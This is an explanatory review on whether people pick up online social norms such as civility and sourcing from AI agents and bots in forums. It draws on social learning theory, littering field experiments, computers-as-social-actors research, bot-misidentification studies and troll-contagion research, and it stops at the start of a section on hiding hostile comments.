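# Do people learn social norms from AI agents in online spaces?

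## How people learn what is normal by watching others

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how its members behave or should behave. In forums, comment sections and group chats, people learn these norms mostly by reading. They see how others write and which posts get approval or criticism, and they adjust their own behavior. Some of the accounts they read are bots, accounts whose posts come from software. An AI agent is a bot that runs on a language model, so it can read a discussion and respond to it instead of posting fixed messages. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test whether people learn norms from AI agents as they do from one another, and most of the concepts they use come from older research on how people learn by watching each other.

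In a hypothetical thread on a town's discussion forum, a resident asks whether the council should close the high street to cars. Five of the fourteen replies come from AI agents that the forum's owner set up to keep conversation going. Each agent gives a source for every factual claim and restates the other side's view before disagreeing with it. The human regulars vary more. A couple have started giving sources too, and one got many downvotes after calling a neighbour an idiot. A woman who joined last week reads the thread and then writes a reply. Does she adopt the norm that the agents display, and does it matter whether she knows they are bots?

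A forum's owner may tell users which accounts are bots (labelled bots) or present the bots as humans (covert bots). An account's perceived identity is what a newcomer believes it to be. This can differ from both the label and the truth, because she may overlook a label or mistake a terse human for a bot.

### What people do and what people approve

The newcomer can learn two kinds of norm from the thread. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others in a setting do, and she forms one by noticing how many commenters give sources. An injunctive norm is what people believe others in a setting approve or disapprove of, and she forms one by noticing the downvotes under the insult. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree, since people mostly do what they approve of. But they can differ, as when nearly everyone in a forum posts sarcastic jabs and nearly everyone complains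 about them.

Descriptive and injunctive norms give people different reasons to act. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that a descriptive norm works as evidence, since what everyone is doing is probably sensible and copying it saves the effort of working out what to do. An injunctive norm works through the prospect of approval or punishment. They took this distinction from Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, who in 1955 had separated two motives for going along with a group. Informational conformity is going along with others because their behaviour seems to be evidence of what is right. Normative conformity is going along with them to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. A person who follows a norm because it looks like good advice is therefore conforming informationally. The newcomer may give a source because sources seem to make an argument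 good, or because she wants to avoid downvotes. The first motive assumes that the others know something, and the second that their good opinion is worth having. She may doubt either assumption if the others are machines.

She also has to decide whose behaviour counts. A reference group is the people whose behaviour and approval someone takes as the standard for their own, and it seldom includes everyone they can see. *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (Bandura, 2001) notes that people often check their opinions against those of such a group when they cannot test them directly, and that a group with peculiar beliefs and few outside ties can sustain very strange views this way. If the newcomer's reference group is the people in this town, five of the fourteen replies are not evidence about it because residents did not write them, but she will still treat them as evidence if she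 believes residents did.

### From watching to doing

Observational learning is acquiring a behaviour by watching someone else do it and seeing what follows. Albert Bandura, the Stanford psychologist who did most to establish the idea, rejected an older account in which people could learn an act only by performing it and being rewarded. In Bandura (1971), *Social Learning Theory*, he argued that children learn a language or a set of customs by first watching competent people, because nobody could pass these on by waiting for each child to hit on the right behaviour and then rewarding it. He divided observational learning into four parts, and a failure in any one is enough to prevent copying.

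Observers must first notice the behaviour. What they see repeatedly depends largely on the people they regularly associate with, so a member of a delinquent gang and a member of a Quaker meeting get very different lessons in aggression. Within a group, members attract more notice if they are likeable or if what they do evidently works. On a forum, what readers notice also depends partly on the order in which the software displays replies, and a few accounts that post constantly can make up much of what a reader sees.

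Observers must then remember what they saw, which they do mostly by turning it into words or images. In Bandura's example, people recall a route through a maze better as a series of left and right turns than as a picture. The newcomer is unlikely to remember any one agent's reply word for word, but she may well remember that "they give links here".

People must also be able to reproduce the behaviour they observe. A small child can learn how to drive by watching from the passenger seat and still be too short to reach the pedals. Behaviour in a forum is usually easy to copy, but giving a source for every claim takes more time and skill than calling someone an idiot.

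The last part is motive. People don't do everything they learn to do, and whether they do something depends largely on what they expect to follow. That expectation can come from their own past rewards, their own standards of conduct, or what they saw happen to somebody else. *Albert Bandura*, a summary of his work from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes his 1965 test of this last source. Children watched a model attack an inflatable doll. Some saw the model rewarded, others saw the model punished, and the rest saw no consequence. Left alone with the doll, the children who had seen the punishment attacked it less than the others did. The experimenter then offered stickers and juice for each of the model's acts that a child could show, and the difference disappeared. All three groups had learned the same amount, but the children who saw the punishment had been holding back. Likewise,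 a forum reader who sees an insult downvoted may stay polite but still learn how people there insult one another.

Bandura held that the basic process of observational learning is the same whether people encounter the behaviour in person, in pictures or in words, so people can learn this way from a comment thread. He also held that people often extract a rule from several examples and apply it to new cases. For example, a newcomer who has read five well-sourced replies about a high street can write a well-sourced reply about school meals.

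Bandura's 2001 article also distinguishes learning from two similar effects. In social prompting, seeing others act leads observers to do something they could already do and had no objection to doing, such as volunteering or ordering a particular drink. In disinhibition, seeing someone break a rule without penalty weakens a restraint the observer already had. Adults know how to sneer and how to be courteous before they join a forum, so much of what they could pick up by watching is whether people there sneer or are courteous, and what goes unpunished.

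### Adults, films and a cat

*Imitation of Film-Mediated Aggressive Models*, a 1963 paper by Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross, examined how much it matters what kind of model children watch. The experiment involved 48 boys and 48 girls from Stanford University's nursery school, most of them between three and five years old, in four groups of 24. One group watched an adult in the same room punch an inflatable doll, hit it with a mallet and shout phrases such as "sock him". Another group watched the same adults do the same things on film. A third watched a film, on what looked like a television set, in which a woman dressed as a cartoon-like black cat attacked the doll. The control group saw no model.

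Afterwards the experimenter mildly frustrated each child by offering attractive toys and then taking them away, and brought the child to a room with a doll, a mallet and other toys. The model was no longer there. Observers scored the child's play in five-second intervals for twenty minutes, counting all aggressive acts and, separately, the acts and phrases that copied the model's.

| Group | Mean total aggression | Mean imitative aggression |
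|---|---|---|
| Live adult | 83 | 21 |
| Adult on film | 92 | 16 |
| Cartoon-like cat on film | 99 | 12 |
| No model | 54 | 3 |

All three groups of children who saw a model showed reliably more total aggression than the control group, and they did not differ reliably from one another. Close imitation was highest among children who saw the live adult and lowest among those who saw the cartoon cat, the reverse of the order for total aggression. Bandura (1973), in *Origins of aggression*, described the cartoon model as somewhat less effective than a real adult at teaching children specific acts, but equally effective at reducing their inhibitions during play.

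The cartoon cat is the closest the classic experiments come to a model that does not look human, but it supports only limited conclusions about chatbots. The cat was played by a person and moved like one, and a three-year-old's idea of a cartoon cat may have little in common with an adult's idea of a chatbot. The children all came from one university nursery. The target was an inflatable toy that invites hitting, the test followed within minutes, and the children had no reason to expect that anyone would object. The control children had watched nothing, so part of the gap might come from the excitement of any lively show. Despite these limits, the difference between the two columns still matters. A model can change how freely people behave without their copying it closely, so counting only exact imitation would underestimate the cat's effect.

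### Litter

Studies of children with a doll reveal little about norms in public places, where people usually judge what others do from what they leave behind. Cialdini and colleagues studied that situation in five field experiments on littering. They chose littering because nearly everyone disapproves of it (the injunctive norm) but many people do it anyway (the descriptive norm), so the two norms can conflict. They argued that a norm governs behaviour only while people are paying attention to it, and that when two norms conflict, people follow the one they are paying attention to.

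In the first experiment, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars in a parking garage with no bin and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The experimenters switched the floor between heavily littered and clean every two hours. On the way to the car, each visitor passed a stranger, an assistant of the experimenters, who either walked by or dropped a handbill on the floor. Overall, 11% of visitors littered in the clean garage and 41% in the littered one. Seeing the stranger drop a handbill drew visitors' attention to the floor and widened this gap. They littered more than those who saw the stranger walk by if the floor was already dirty, and less if it was clean, whereas simple imitation would have raised littering in both cases.

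The drop in littering in the clean garage was small and could have been chance. The experimenters tried again at an amusement park, where 358 visitors took a handbill and turned into a walkway with zero to sixteen handbills already on the ground. When there were none, 18% of visitors littered, compared with 10% when there was one and about 40% when there were the most. The drop from 18% to 10% was again too small to be reliable. A third experiment, beside the mailboxes of a women's dormitory with 484 residents, gave a clear result. Among residents who found a flier in their mailbox, 10.7% dropped it when the floor was clean, 3.6% when the only litter was a hollowed-out end of watermelon, and 26.7% when the floor was strewn with rubbish. Cialdini and colleagues reasoned that one conspicuous piece of litter makes people notice how clean the rest is.

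The fourth experiment was prompted by an accident during the first, when a strong wind blew the garage litter into a neat line against a wall. Almost nobody littered that day, even after the stranger dropped a handbill. The experimenters guessed that the litter looked swept, and that visitors took sweeping as a sign that people disapprove of littering. They repeated the experiment with 127 visitors, leaving the litter scattered for some and sweeping it into three piles for others.

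| State of the floor | Stranger walks by | Stranger drops a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (first experiment) | 14% | 6% |
| Littered (first experiment) | 32% | 54% |
| Littered, scattered (fourth experiment) | 33% | 45% |
| Littered, swept into piles (fourth experiment) | 29% | 18% |

When nothing drew their attention to the floor, people littered about as often among swept piles as among scattered rubbish. When the stranger drew their attention there, 18% littered among swept piles and 45% among scattered rubbish. The last experiment had no stranger and varied only the text of the handbills on 259 cars at a public library. Messages less related to littering reminded people less of the norm. Drivers littered 10% of the handbills that asked them not to litter, 15% of those about recycling, 18% of those about turning off lights, 22% of those about voting, and 25% of those that recommended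 the local art museum.

Cialdini and colleagues conceded a weakness in all five experiments. They could not stop people in a garage to ask what they had noticed or thought, so they had to infer the shift of attention, on which the theory depends, from the littering rates. A single piece of litter might, for instance, have reminded people that society frowns on littering, in which case the injunctive norm would explain the result. Later experiments gave the theory more support. Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, found with 552 adults that people obeyed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to it.

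The watermelon rind finding has replicated less well. *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered field experiments and one online experiment, with 1,798 participants in total. People littered less in clean places than in littered ones, as in earlier work. But a single piece of litter in a clean place led to as much littering as a fully littered place did, the reverse of the 1990 finding. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021) replied in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing* that features of the new field experiments had put people in a state of high arousal, which narrows what they perceive and consider. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and Kallgren and colleagues had also used arousal as one way to focus people on the norm. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A focus theory of normative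 conduct*, lists the outcome as mixed, which seems fair.

There is solid evidence that visible traces of what others have done change what people do next. How attention affects this influence is less certain, and the answer matters for a forum. If the 1990 result is correct, one crude insult in a courteous thread should remind readers how courteous everyone else is being, whereas the 2021 result suggests the insult would start a decline in courtesy.

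Not everyone follows a bad example. In *The power of a bad example*, Dur and Vollaard had cleaners come far less often to a randomly chosen part of a residential area for three months. They found evidence that some residents copied the litterers and others began to clean up after themselves, so an average effect can hide both responses.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

If the newcomer gives a source in her reply, saying that she has "learned the forum's norm" could mean three different things, each of which has to be measured separately.

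The simplest outcome is immediate copying. Someone gives a source because the replies above theirs did, and those replies are still on the screen. Bandura compared immediate imitation, which takes very little mental effort, to drawing a car in front of you, and later imitation to drawing it from memory. The garage and dormitory experiments measured only immediate copying, since people made their choice a few steps from the evidence of what others had done.

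Another possibility is that her belief about what is normal changes. If asked how most members of the forum argue, she would now say that they give sources, whether or not she does so herself. Belief and behaviour can change separately, and even in opposite directions. In the follow-up experiment by Bergquist and colleagues, people were more convinced that others did not litter in a place with a single piece of litter than in a clean one, yet in the field a single piece had led to more littering. The children who saw Bandura's model punished showed a similar gap, since they had learned the behaviour but did not perform it. Researchers therefore have to ask people about their beliefs to detect a change in them.

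Learning a norm has the widest consequences when people carry the behaviour into a new setting among other people. The newcomer might leave the thread, join a parents' group that has no AI agents, and give sources there too, or treat the parents with the courtesy or contempt that she saw the agents use. Spillover occurs when exposure to a bot changes how someone treats other people. Evidence of copying does not establish it. Bandura's children did act in a room that the model had left, which is a step towards showing spillover, but they acted on a doll and within the hour. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* directly tested whether reminding people of a norm in one place would affect their behaviour in another. After people's attention was drawn to disapproval of littering, they littered less both in the same place and in a different one. The effects of drawing attention to what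 others did generalised much less across settings.

If the same holds online, a reader who has only noticed that most accounts in a thread give sources may stop giving them as soon as she leaves. She is more likely to keep giving them elsewhere if she has come to believe that people disapprove of unsupported claims. An experimenter who looks only at her next comment in the thread cannot tell whether she holds that belief or is just doing what most accounts do.

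## Why a machine's behaviour might or might not count

Suppose the newcomer to the thread about the high street sees a label that marks five of the accounts replying as bots. Theorists disagree about whether she will still pick up their habit of giving sources. Some researchers who study how people use computers have argued since the 1990s that people apply social rules to machines without thinking, in which case the label should change little. Work on reference groups, and on how people decide what has a mind, suggests that the label should matter. On this view, a program's behaviour is a poor guide to what members of the forum do or want, because the program is not a member and does not approve of anything.

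### Computers as social actors

People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when someone else does. In 1994, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues tested whether this also happens with computers. Each student took a lesson and a test on American culture on a desktop computer, which then marked the test and praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as though the students were being polite to the computer. The computer had no pictures or voice and never called itself "I".

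Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, concluded from this and similar experiments that people respond to computers and television as they respond to other people, and that "thinking will not make it go away". They argued that the brain evolved when only living creatures gave off rich social signals, so it reacts to any such signal as if a person had sent it. This reaction differs from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that an object has human traits. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes and other social rules to computers, and described the behaviour as mindless. The theory is called Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that people in these experiments favoured computers on their own team, even while they denied that computers warranted social treatment.

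If the theory is right, the newcomer can know that an account is a bot and still react to it as they would to a human member. But nearly all of this work measured how people treat the computer, not whether they take its conduct as a model for treating other people. The team result comes closest to addressing the second question, because it suggests that people can count a machine as one of their own group.

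The politeness result did not replicate when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts with 132 participants and a plain desktop computer. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the same machine or on the other. Heyselaar attributes the original result to novelty, because the students of 1994 used computers mainly for email and word processing and had rarely used one that behaved socially. She concedes that her participants may have been polite in both rooms because they assumed that all computers share data, and that she tested only politeness.

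Novelty is a plausible but untested explanation. Heyselaar sorts the mixed results of other experiments by the age of the technology. Experiments with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016 succeeded, while one with a text chatbot in 2003 did not. But it is a stretch to call a chatbot familiar in 2003 and a robot new in 2016. The original comparison also had only ten students in each group, and such a small experiment can easily exaggerate an effect.

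Other evidence is mixed too. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) also found politeness towards computers, but FORRT's replication atlas records that Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tried and failed to find the same effect with robots. *One size fits all?* reports that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots with a human conversational style and reproduced only some of its results, generally with smaller effects.

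Supporters of CASA reply that a desktop computer is the wrong test. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots built on language models are still new and give much stronger social cues. That is reasonable, but anyone who argues this gives up the claim that everyone responds socially to machines automatically and that the response does not fade with experience. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, had already revised the theory to allow that people develop separate rules for dealing with machines. Someone who has used chatbots for years may have learned that they are always courteous. If so, another courteous bot would not suggest to her that courtesy is the custom in this forum.

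### What a known bot can show

A known bot falls outside a reference group made up of townspeople, so its replies should not change what the newcomer thinks townspeople do. Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, tested a related idea with 1,021 Swiss social media users. Participants read a post about "digital immortality", the use of chatbots or avatars to simulate the dead. Some saw a note saying that an online friend had recommended the post, some that an algorithm had recommended it, and some that an algorithm had recommended it because it was the most read. The rest saw no note. The notes did not change how common or how acceptable participants thought it was to discuss the subject. Participants' beliefs about their own social circle predicted their intention to discuss it better than their beliefs about social media users in general.

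This fits the idea that people follow the groups closest to them, but it is only weak evidence about bots as participants, because the algorithm chose the post and did not write it. The notes may also have been too subtle to have an effect. Participants who read that a friend had recommended the post were asked how far they agreed that a social contact had recommended it. Their average rating was only 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 2 in the other groups.

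Approval raises a separate difficulty, because only something with a mind can approve or disapprove. Research on mind perception measures how far people credit others, including animals and machines, with thought and feeling. In one experiment, 500 Americans read a tweet praising a politician from the party they opposed. The experimenters told some that a human had posted it and others that a bot had. On seven-point scales, the bot group rated the author's capacity for thought and feeling at 2.1, compared with 3.6 in the human group, and their trust in the message at 1.7, compared with 3.0. Some of the gap may have arisen because the bot group had also read about bots that post identical messages in bulk and had seen an example.

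A reader could still learn something about people from a known bot. If the forum's owner runs agents that sneer, a reader may reasonably guess that the moderators will not punish sneering, which is the disinhibition that Bandura described. Upvotes from human members show their approval even when a bot wrote the reply. Some bots also represent a group of people. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers gave bots the role of Democrats or Republicans. Democrats in the study greatly underestimated how favourably Republicans viewed environmentally friendly products. The bots had more extreme views than the people they represented, but the researchers argue that a learner benefits from any bot that is closer to the truth than her own first guess.

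### Trusting a machine's judgement without wanting its approval

Among people, informational and normative conformity usually lead to the same behaviour, since a neighbour can be both well informed and worth pleasing. With a machine, they can lead to different behaviour. Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, separated the two by using partners who sometimes gave way.

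Sixty people watched a series of dots on a screen, marked where the first had appeared, and rated their confidence. They then saw a partner's estimate, and on alternate turns the participant or the partner could revise. Participants believed that two of their four partners were computers and two were people they had met in the laboratory, but software simulated all four. One "human" and one "computer" moved a long way towards the participant's estimates, and the other two hardly moved. Participants who were unsure of their own estimates shifted towards both kinds of partner, which is informational conformity. They also gave way in return to "humans" who had given way to them, which is a normative response, but they did not do this with computers.

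Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, measured how much weight people give to human and AI diagnoses. Sixty Americans played an assistant physician choosing between two illnesses. They knew one symptom and had seen up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. They were told that every symptom and diagnosis was 66.7% accurate, so an ideal reasoner would give each piece of evidence a weight of 1. Participants gave 1.41 to the symptom, 1.00 to a human diagnosis and 0.87 to an AI diagnosis.

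Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap between 1.00 and 0.87 to normative influence because the advisers were equally accurate. This explanation is open to doubt, since nobody in the task could approve or disapprove of anything, and participants may not have believed that the AI was as good as the instructions claimed, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. The gap also disappeared in their second study, in which the advisers varied in accuracy. Still, research on robots shows a similar pattern. According to the review *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, when researchers separated informational from normative influence, people took information about equally from computers, robots and humans, but felt social pressure mostly from humans.

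Such tasks have correct answers whatever anybody thinks. A dot appears in one place and a patient has one illness, so a computer can be right about them. But what is normal in a forum consists of what its members do and approve of, and a bot's conduct does not determine that. If an agent shows the newcomer how to build a well-sourced argument, she may copy it because the argument is good, without learning that townspeople argue that way. This suggests that labelled bots pass on useful techniques more easily than customs. Insults are rarely useful as a technique, so someone who picks them up from a known bot is probably either responding automatically, as Nass would have predicted, or concluding that nobody will stop her.

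### Mistaken identity

These arguments concern bots that readers recognise, and readers often misjudge who wrote a comment.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in small groups by text chat, without being told that some of their teammates were AI agents. Afterwards they judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they were not sure. They judged 32% of the AI agents and 28% of the humans to be AI. Software that analysed the same conversations could tell the two apart with high accuracy, but participants relied on the wrong clues, including fast replies, phrases that sounded scripted, and disagreement. Those who knew more about AI did no better.

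People can identify machines more accurately when they are looking for them. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), human judges distinguished AI agents from people with 72% accuracy, but their task was to spot the machines, and the machines wrote much longer messages than the people did. Forum readers seldom set out to test every account, so the undisclosed teammates are probably the better comparison. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers of AI-generated Reddit discussions gave politeness and the absence of swearing as signs that a machine had written them. If other readers share that stereotype, an abusive covert bot will look more human than a courteous one.

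People also mistake humans for bots, and their politics biases the error. Four surveys of 1,986 Americans in total found what the researchers named a political bot bias. In one survey, 491 people rated tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Liberal tweets averaged 3.7 among Republicans and 3.2 among Democrats, while conservative tweets averaged 4.4 among Democrats and 3.8 among Republicans. The bias was asymmetrical, since Republicans rated tweets from the two sides about equally. A second survey mixed human tweets with tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll factory, and the researchers classed the Russian tweets as bot tweets. People rated these as more bot-like overall, but the partisan bias was just as large for both kinds. *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020) found that, among 656 participants judging Twitter profiles, Republicans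 tended to take conservative bots for humans and Democrats tended to take conservative humans for bots.

General suspicion makes matters worse. In two experiments, 964 online workers estimated on average that 32% of social media accounts were bots. After trying to sort 20 Twitter profiles into bots and humans, they raised the estimate to 38%. They also became less confident in their ability to spot bots, though their earlier confidence had barely predicted their accuracy. There was no control group, so answering the same questions twice may explain part of the change. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) also found, in *You are a Bot!*, that Twitter users increasingly called others bots to discredit and dehumanise them in political arguments.

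People's suspicions about bots do have some basis, though. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed more than a million checks that members of the public ran on Botometer, a service that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. The accounts that people checked were typically older, more active and better followed than average, and hardly more likely to have the name and long string of digits that many people associate with bots. Accounts that many people suspected had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. This suggests that suspicion shared by many people is better evidence than one person's hunch, which is weak on its own.

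Newcomers get a distorted picture of a forum's norms when they mistake bots for people or people for bots. They give a covert bot's behaviour the same weight as a person's, and they disregard a real member's behaviour if they think she is a bot. Labels could reduce the first error, but labelling only some bots may make the unlabelled ones seem more human. Elmas cites an experiment in which marking some content as AI-generated made the unmarked content beside it seem more authentic.

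### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these possibilities play out. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate what happens in any real forum. A thread has 14 comments by humans, of which 2 are uncivil, meaning that they contain insults, mockery or hostile language. It also has 6 comments by bots, of which 4 are uncivil. An observer gives each human comment a weight of 1 and each bot comment a weight *w*. The share of uncivil comments that she perceives is

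(2 + 4*w*) / (14 + 6*w*)

If she reacts to bots as she does to people, as CASA predicts, *w* is 1 and the thread seems 30% uncivil to her. If she ignores bots, as a strict reading of reference groups implies, *w* is 0 and it seems 14% uncivil, the rate among humans. At *w* = 0.5, it seems 23.5% uncivil.

These figures assume that she knows which accounts are bots. Suppose instead that the bots are unlabelled and she ignores every account she suspects. If she suspects 32% of the bots and 28% of the humans, the rates that Yan and colleagues found, she will on average see a thread that is about 29% uncivil. This barely helps, because she ignores human comments nearly as often as bot comments.

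If people then act on what they see, each person starts at the human rate of 14% and moves halfway towards the share of incivility she perceives. At full weight, the human rate rises to 22% in the first round. This extra human incivility adds to the bots' own and raises the perceived share to 35%, and people again move halfway from 14% towards that share. The changes get smaller with each round until the rate is stable.

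| Weight given to bot comments | Share perceived at first | Human rate after one round | Human rate once stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 19% | 22% |
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The bots raise the human rate by 12 points at full weight and by 8 points at half weight, so a label that makes people give bots half as much weight still leaves about two-thirds of the harm. This is partly because a discounted comment also adds less to the total that the observer divides by. The rest comes from people copying each other. Once a few humans have become ruder, their comments carry no label and others give them full weight. To halve the eventual rise, the weight would have to drop to about 0.35. If people discounted bots only as much as participants in the medical task discounted AI clinicians, the human rate would settle at about 25%, almost as high as with no discount.

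The halfway rule is arbitrary, and real people are less uniform. Some become more polite when they see incivility, as some residents in Dur and Vollaard's study cleared up litter, and a few such people would lower every figure. A larger share of bots would raise the figures. If half of readers overlook the labels and give bots full weight, while the other half see the labels and ignore the bots, the human rate settles at about 21%. Even the readers who ignore the bots end up at about 18%, because they still copy neighbours who do not.

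## How rude and civil comments spread between people online

The worked example assumed that readers move halfway towards the incivility they perceive. Researchers have measured how far people move when other people write the rude comments. Those measurements are the baseline for judging any effect of bots.

Contagion is the spread of a behaviour from one person to others who saw it. Rude comments cluster in threads, but they can do so without anyone learning a norm. An insult may put readers in a bad mood or provoke them to retaliate. Hostile people may also seek out hostile threads, without those threads changing their behaviour. The distinction matters for bots because a bot's insult can anger a reader even if she learns nothing from it about her community's norms.

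### A hard quiz and a hostile thread

Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested the effects of mood and other people's example together. They recruited 667 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them a five-minute quiz. Half got easy questions, such as unscrambling "PAPHY", and half got hard ones, such as "DEANYON". The researchers then told everyone how their score compared with a supposed average of eight out of 15, which had been fixed in advance. People averaged 11.2 correct answers on the easy quiz and 1.9 on the hard one. A questionnaire showed that the hard quiz left people angrier, more tense and more tired.

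Participants then read a short article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders and had to write at least one comment under it. The thread began with three troll posts for half the participants and three measured comments for the rest. The researchers ran eight copies of the thread for each combination of quiz and opening, so that one unusual commenter could not determine the result. Two raters, who did not know which copy a comment came from, labelled it a troll post if it was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke an angry response.

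| Opening of the thread | Troll posts after the easy quiz | Troll posts after the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Measured comments | 35% | 49% |
| Troll posts | 47% | 68% |

The hostile opening alone added 12 percentage points, the hard quiz alone added 14, and the two together added 33, which nearly doubled the rate. The combined effect was not reliably larger than the separate effects would predict. The rate was 35% even in the calmest condition, partly because the definition included sarcasm and off-topic remarks. The researchers paid people to comment under random usernames.

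Participants did not choose their threads, so hostile people could not have gathered in the hostile ones. The remaining explanations are norm learning and irritation. Cheng and colleagues favour an explanation close to what Bandura called disinhibition, in which many participants disliked the article and the troll posts suggested that it was acceptable to say so bluntly. But three sneering comments can also annoy people, and the quiz showed that annoyance is enough to raise trolling. The researchers measured mood after the quiz but before the thread, so they could not tell whether the troll posts had worsened it.

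### Sixteen million comments on CNN.com

The same team then analysed 16.5 million reader comments posted on CNN.com between December 2012 and August 2013. They counted a comment as a troll post if other readers had flagged it as abusive, which was the case for 3.5% of comments. About a quarter of the flagged posts came from people with no earlier flagged post, so habitual trolls did not write all of them. The researchers left out banned users and paired discussions on the same topic that had started on the same weekday and grown to the same length.

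When readers flagged the first post in a discussion, they flagged 3.1% of other people's later posts, compared with 1.7% when the first post was not flagged. The gap was smaller in the second half of the discussion, at 2.1% against 1.3%. When the first three posts were all flagged, the rate for later posts was 7.1%. Some articles are more inflammatory than others, so the researchers also compared chains of replies under the same article. The rate for later posts was 9.6% in chains that began with a flagged post and 5.9% in other chains.

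When the fifth post in a chain came from someone new to the chain, readers flagged it 2% of the time if they had flagged none of the previous four posts, 7% if they had flagged one, and 49% if they had flagged all four. This rise can't simply be attributed to the bad examples, because four abusive posts in a row are a quarrel, and people who join a quarrel have usually chosen to. Readers who report one post may also look harder at the posts around it.

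Cheng and colleagues tested whether trolling carried over between discussions by comparing pairs of users who had commented in the same discussion and had no earlier flags. If one user's post was flagged there, that user's next post in a different discussion had a 4.6% chance of being flagged, against 2.1% for the other user. For people who had only taken part in a chain where someone else's post was flagged, the chance was 2.2%, compared with 1.7% for people from chains with no flagged posts. This second comparison comes closest to showing that exposure to other people's trolling affects later behavior elsewhere, and the difference amounts to one extra flagged post in every 200.

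The carry-over also faded quickly. After a flagged post, a user was most likely to have another post flagged if they posted again within five minutes, and the chance began to fall after about ten. That fits a passing bad mood better than a learned norm, since a belief about how CNN's readers argue should last longer than that. The evidence is not conclusive, because people with more self-control may wait longer before posting again.

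Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict which posts would be flagged, scoring their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the posts just before a given post scored 0.74, and those based on who wrote it scored 0.66. The researchers concluded that trolling depends more on the situation than on the person. The scores support this less strongly than they seem to, because the preceding posts also indicate what kind of person the thread attracts.

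### The first answer to an insult

What follows an insult in a thread may depend on how the first person answers it. Aleksandric, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Social Norms*, studied this in 9,107 Twitter conversations from 2021 and 2023, each with at least one toxic reply. They measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they would leave the discussion. They counted a score of 0.7 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, as toxic.

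When the first answer to the toxic reply was more toxic, a larger share of the replies that followed were toxic, but the link was weak. That share was five percentage points higher when the first answer was at the top of the toxicity scale than when it was at the bottom, and the whole statistical model explained 2.3% of the variation between threads. About 30% fewer people posted non-toxic replies when the first answer was fully toxic.

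In a sample they checked by hand, the researchers found 61 conversations in which the first toxic reply attacked a person or group. Someone objected politely or defended the target in only 12 of them. The researchers suggest that users may take the lack of objection as a sign that abuse is acceptable. This is plausible, but they didn't measure what users thought, and users may equally have stayed out because they expected to be abused themselves. The researchers also controlled for the broad topic of each conversation but not for how bitter each dispute was, and a bitter dispute would produce both a toxic first reply and a toxic thread.

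### Good comments spread too

Facebook controls the order in which people see comments, so it could test cause and effect by experiment. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (Berry and Taylor, 2017) reports a trial on large public Facebook Pages in the summer of 2016, covering 25.9 million people and 6.7 million posts. Each time a person in the trial opened a post, the software randomly put either the newest comments or those with the best response from other users at the top.

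The study measured comment quality, which overlaps with civility but is broader. Professional raters scored 100,000 comments from 1, for spam, aggression or irrelevance, to 5, for an exceptional contribution. The researchers trained a program on these ratings to predict whether a comment added to the conversation. Ranking by response raised the average predicted quality of the top comments from 0.2 to 0.45, and people who saw them were 50% more likely to write a high-quality comment.

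The rise in quality came from the same people writing better comments, rather than from better commenters speaking up while worse ones kept quiet. Berry and Taylor compared comments from the trial with those people had written in the two weeks before it. Among people with at least ten earlier comments, quality rose at every level, from the habitually poor commenters to the best, and the number of comments hardly changed. Berry and Taylor attribute the improvement to a descriptive norm, and the wording of the comments partly supports this. Most people did not borrow words from the comments above theirs, and on average their language became slightly less similar to what they had read. Only the best commenters' language became more similar. People seem to have picked up a standard and applied it in their own words, much as Bandura described.

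The trial could not separate the effect of seeing what others do from the effect of seeing what others approve of, because the top comments were there because they were popular. Some of the poor comments only tagged a friend, so part of the gain may have been fewer of these. To avoid carry-over, the trial included only a few of the posts each person saw, so it doesn't show whether better habits last.

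### Hiding hostile comments

If rude comments make people ruder, hiding them should make people more polite. Three large experiments have tested versions of this, with conflicting results.

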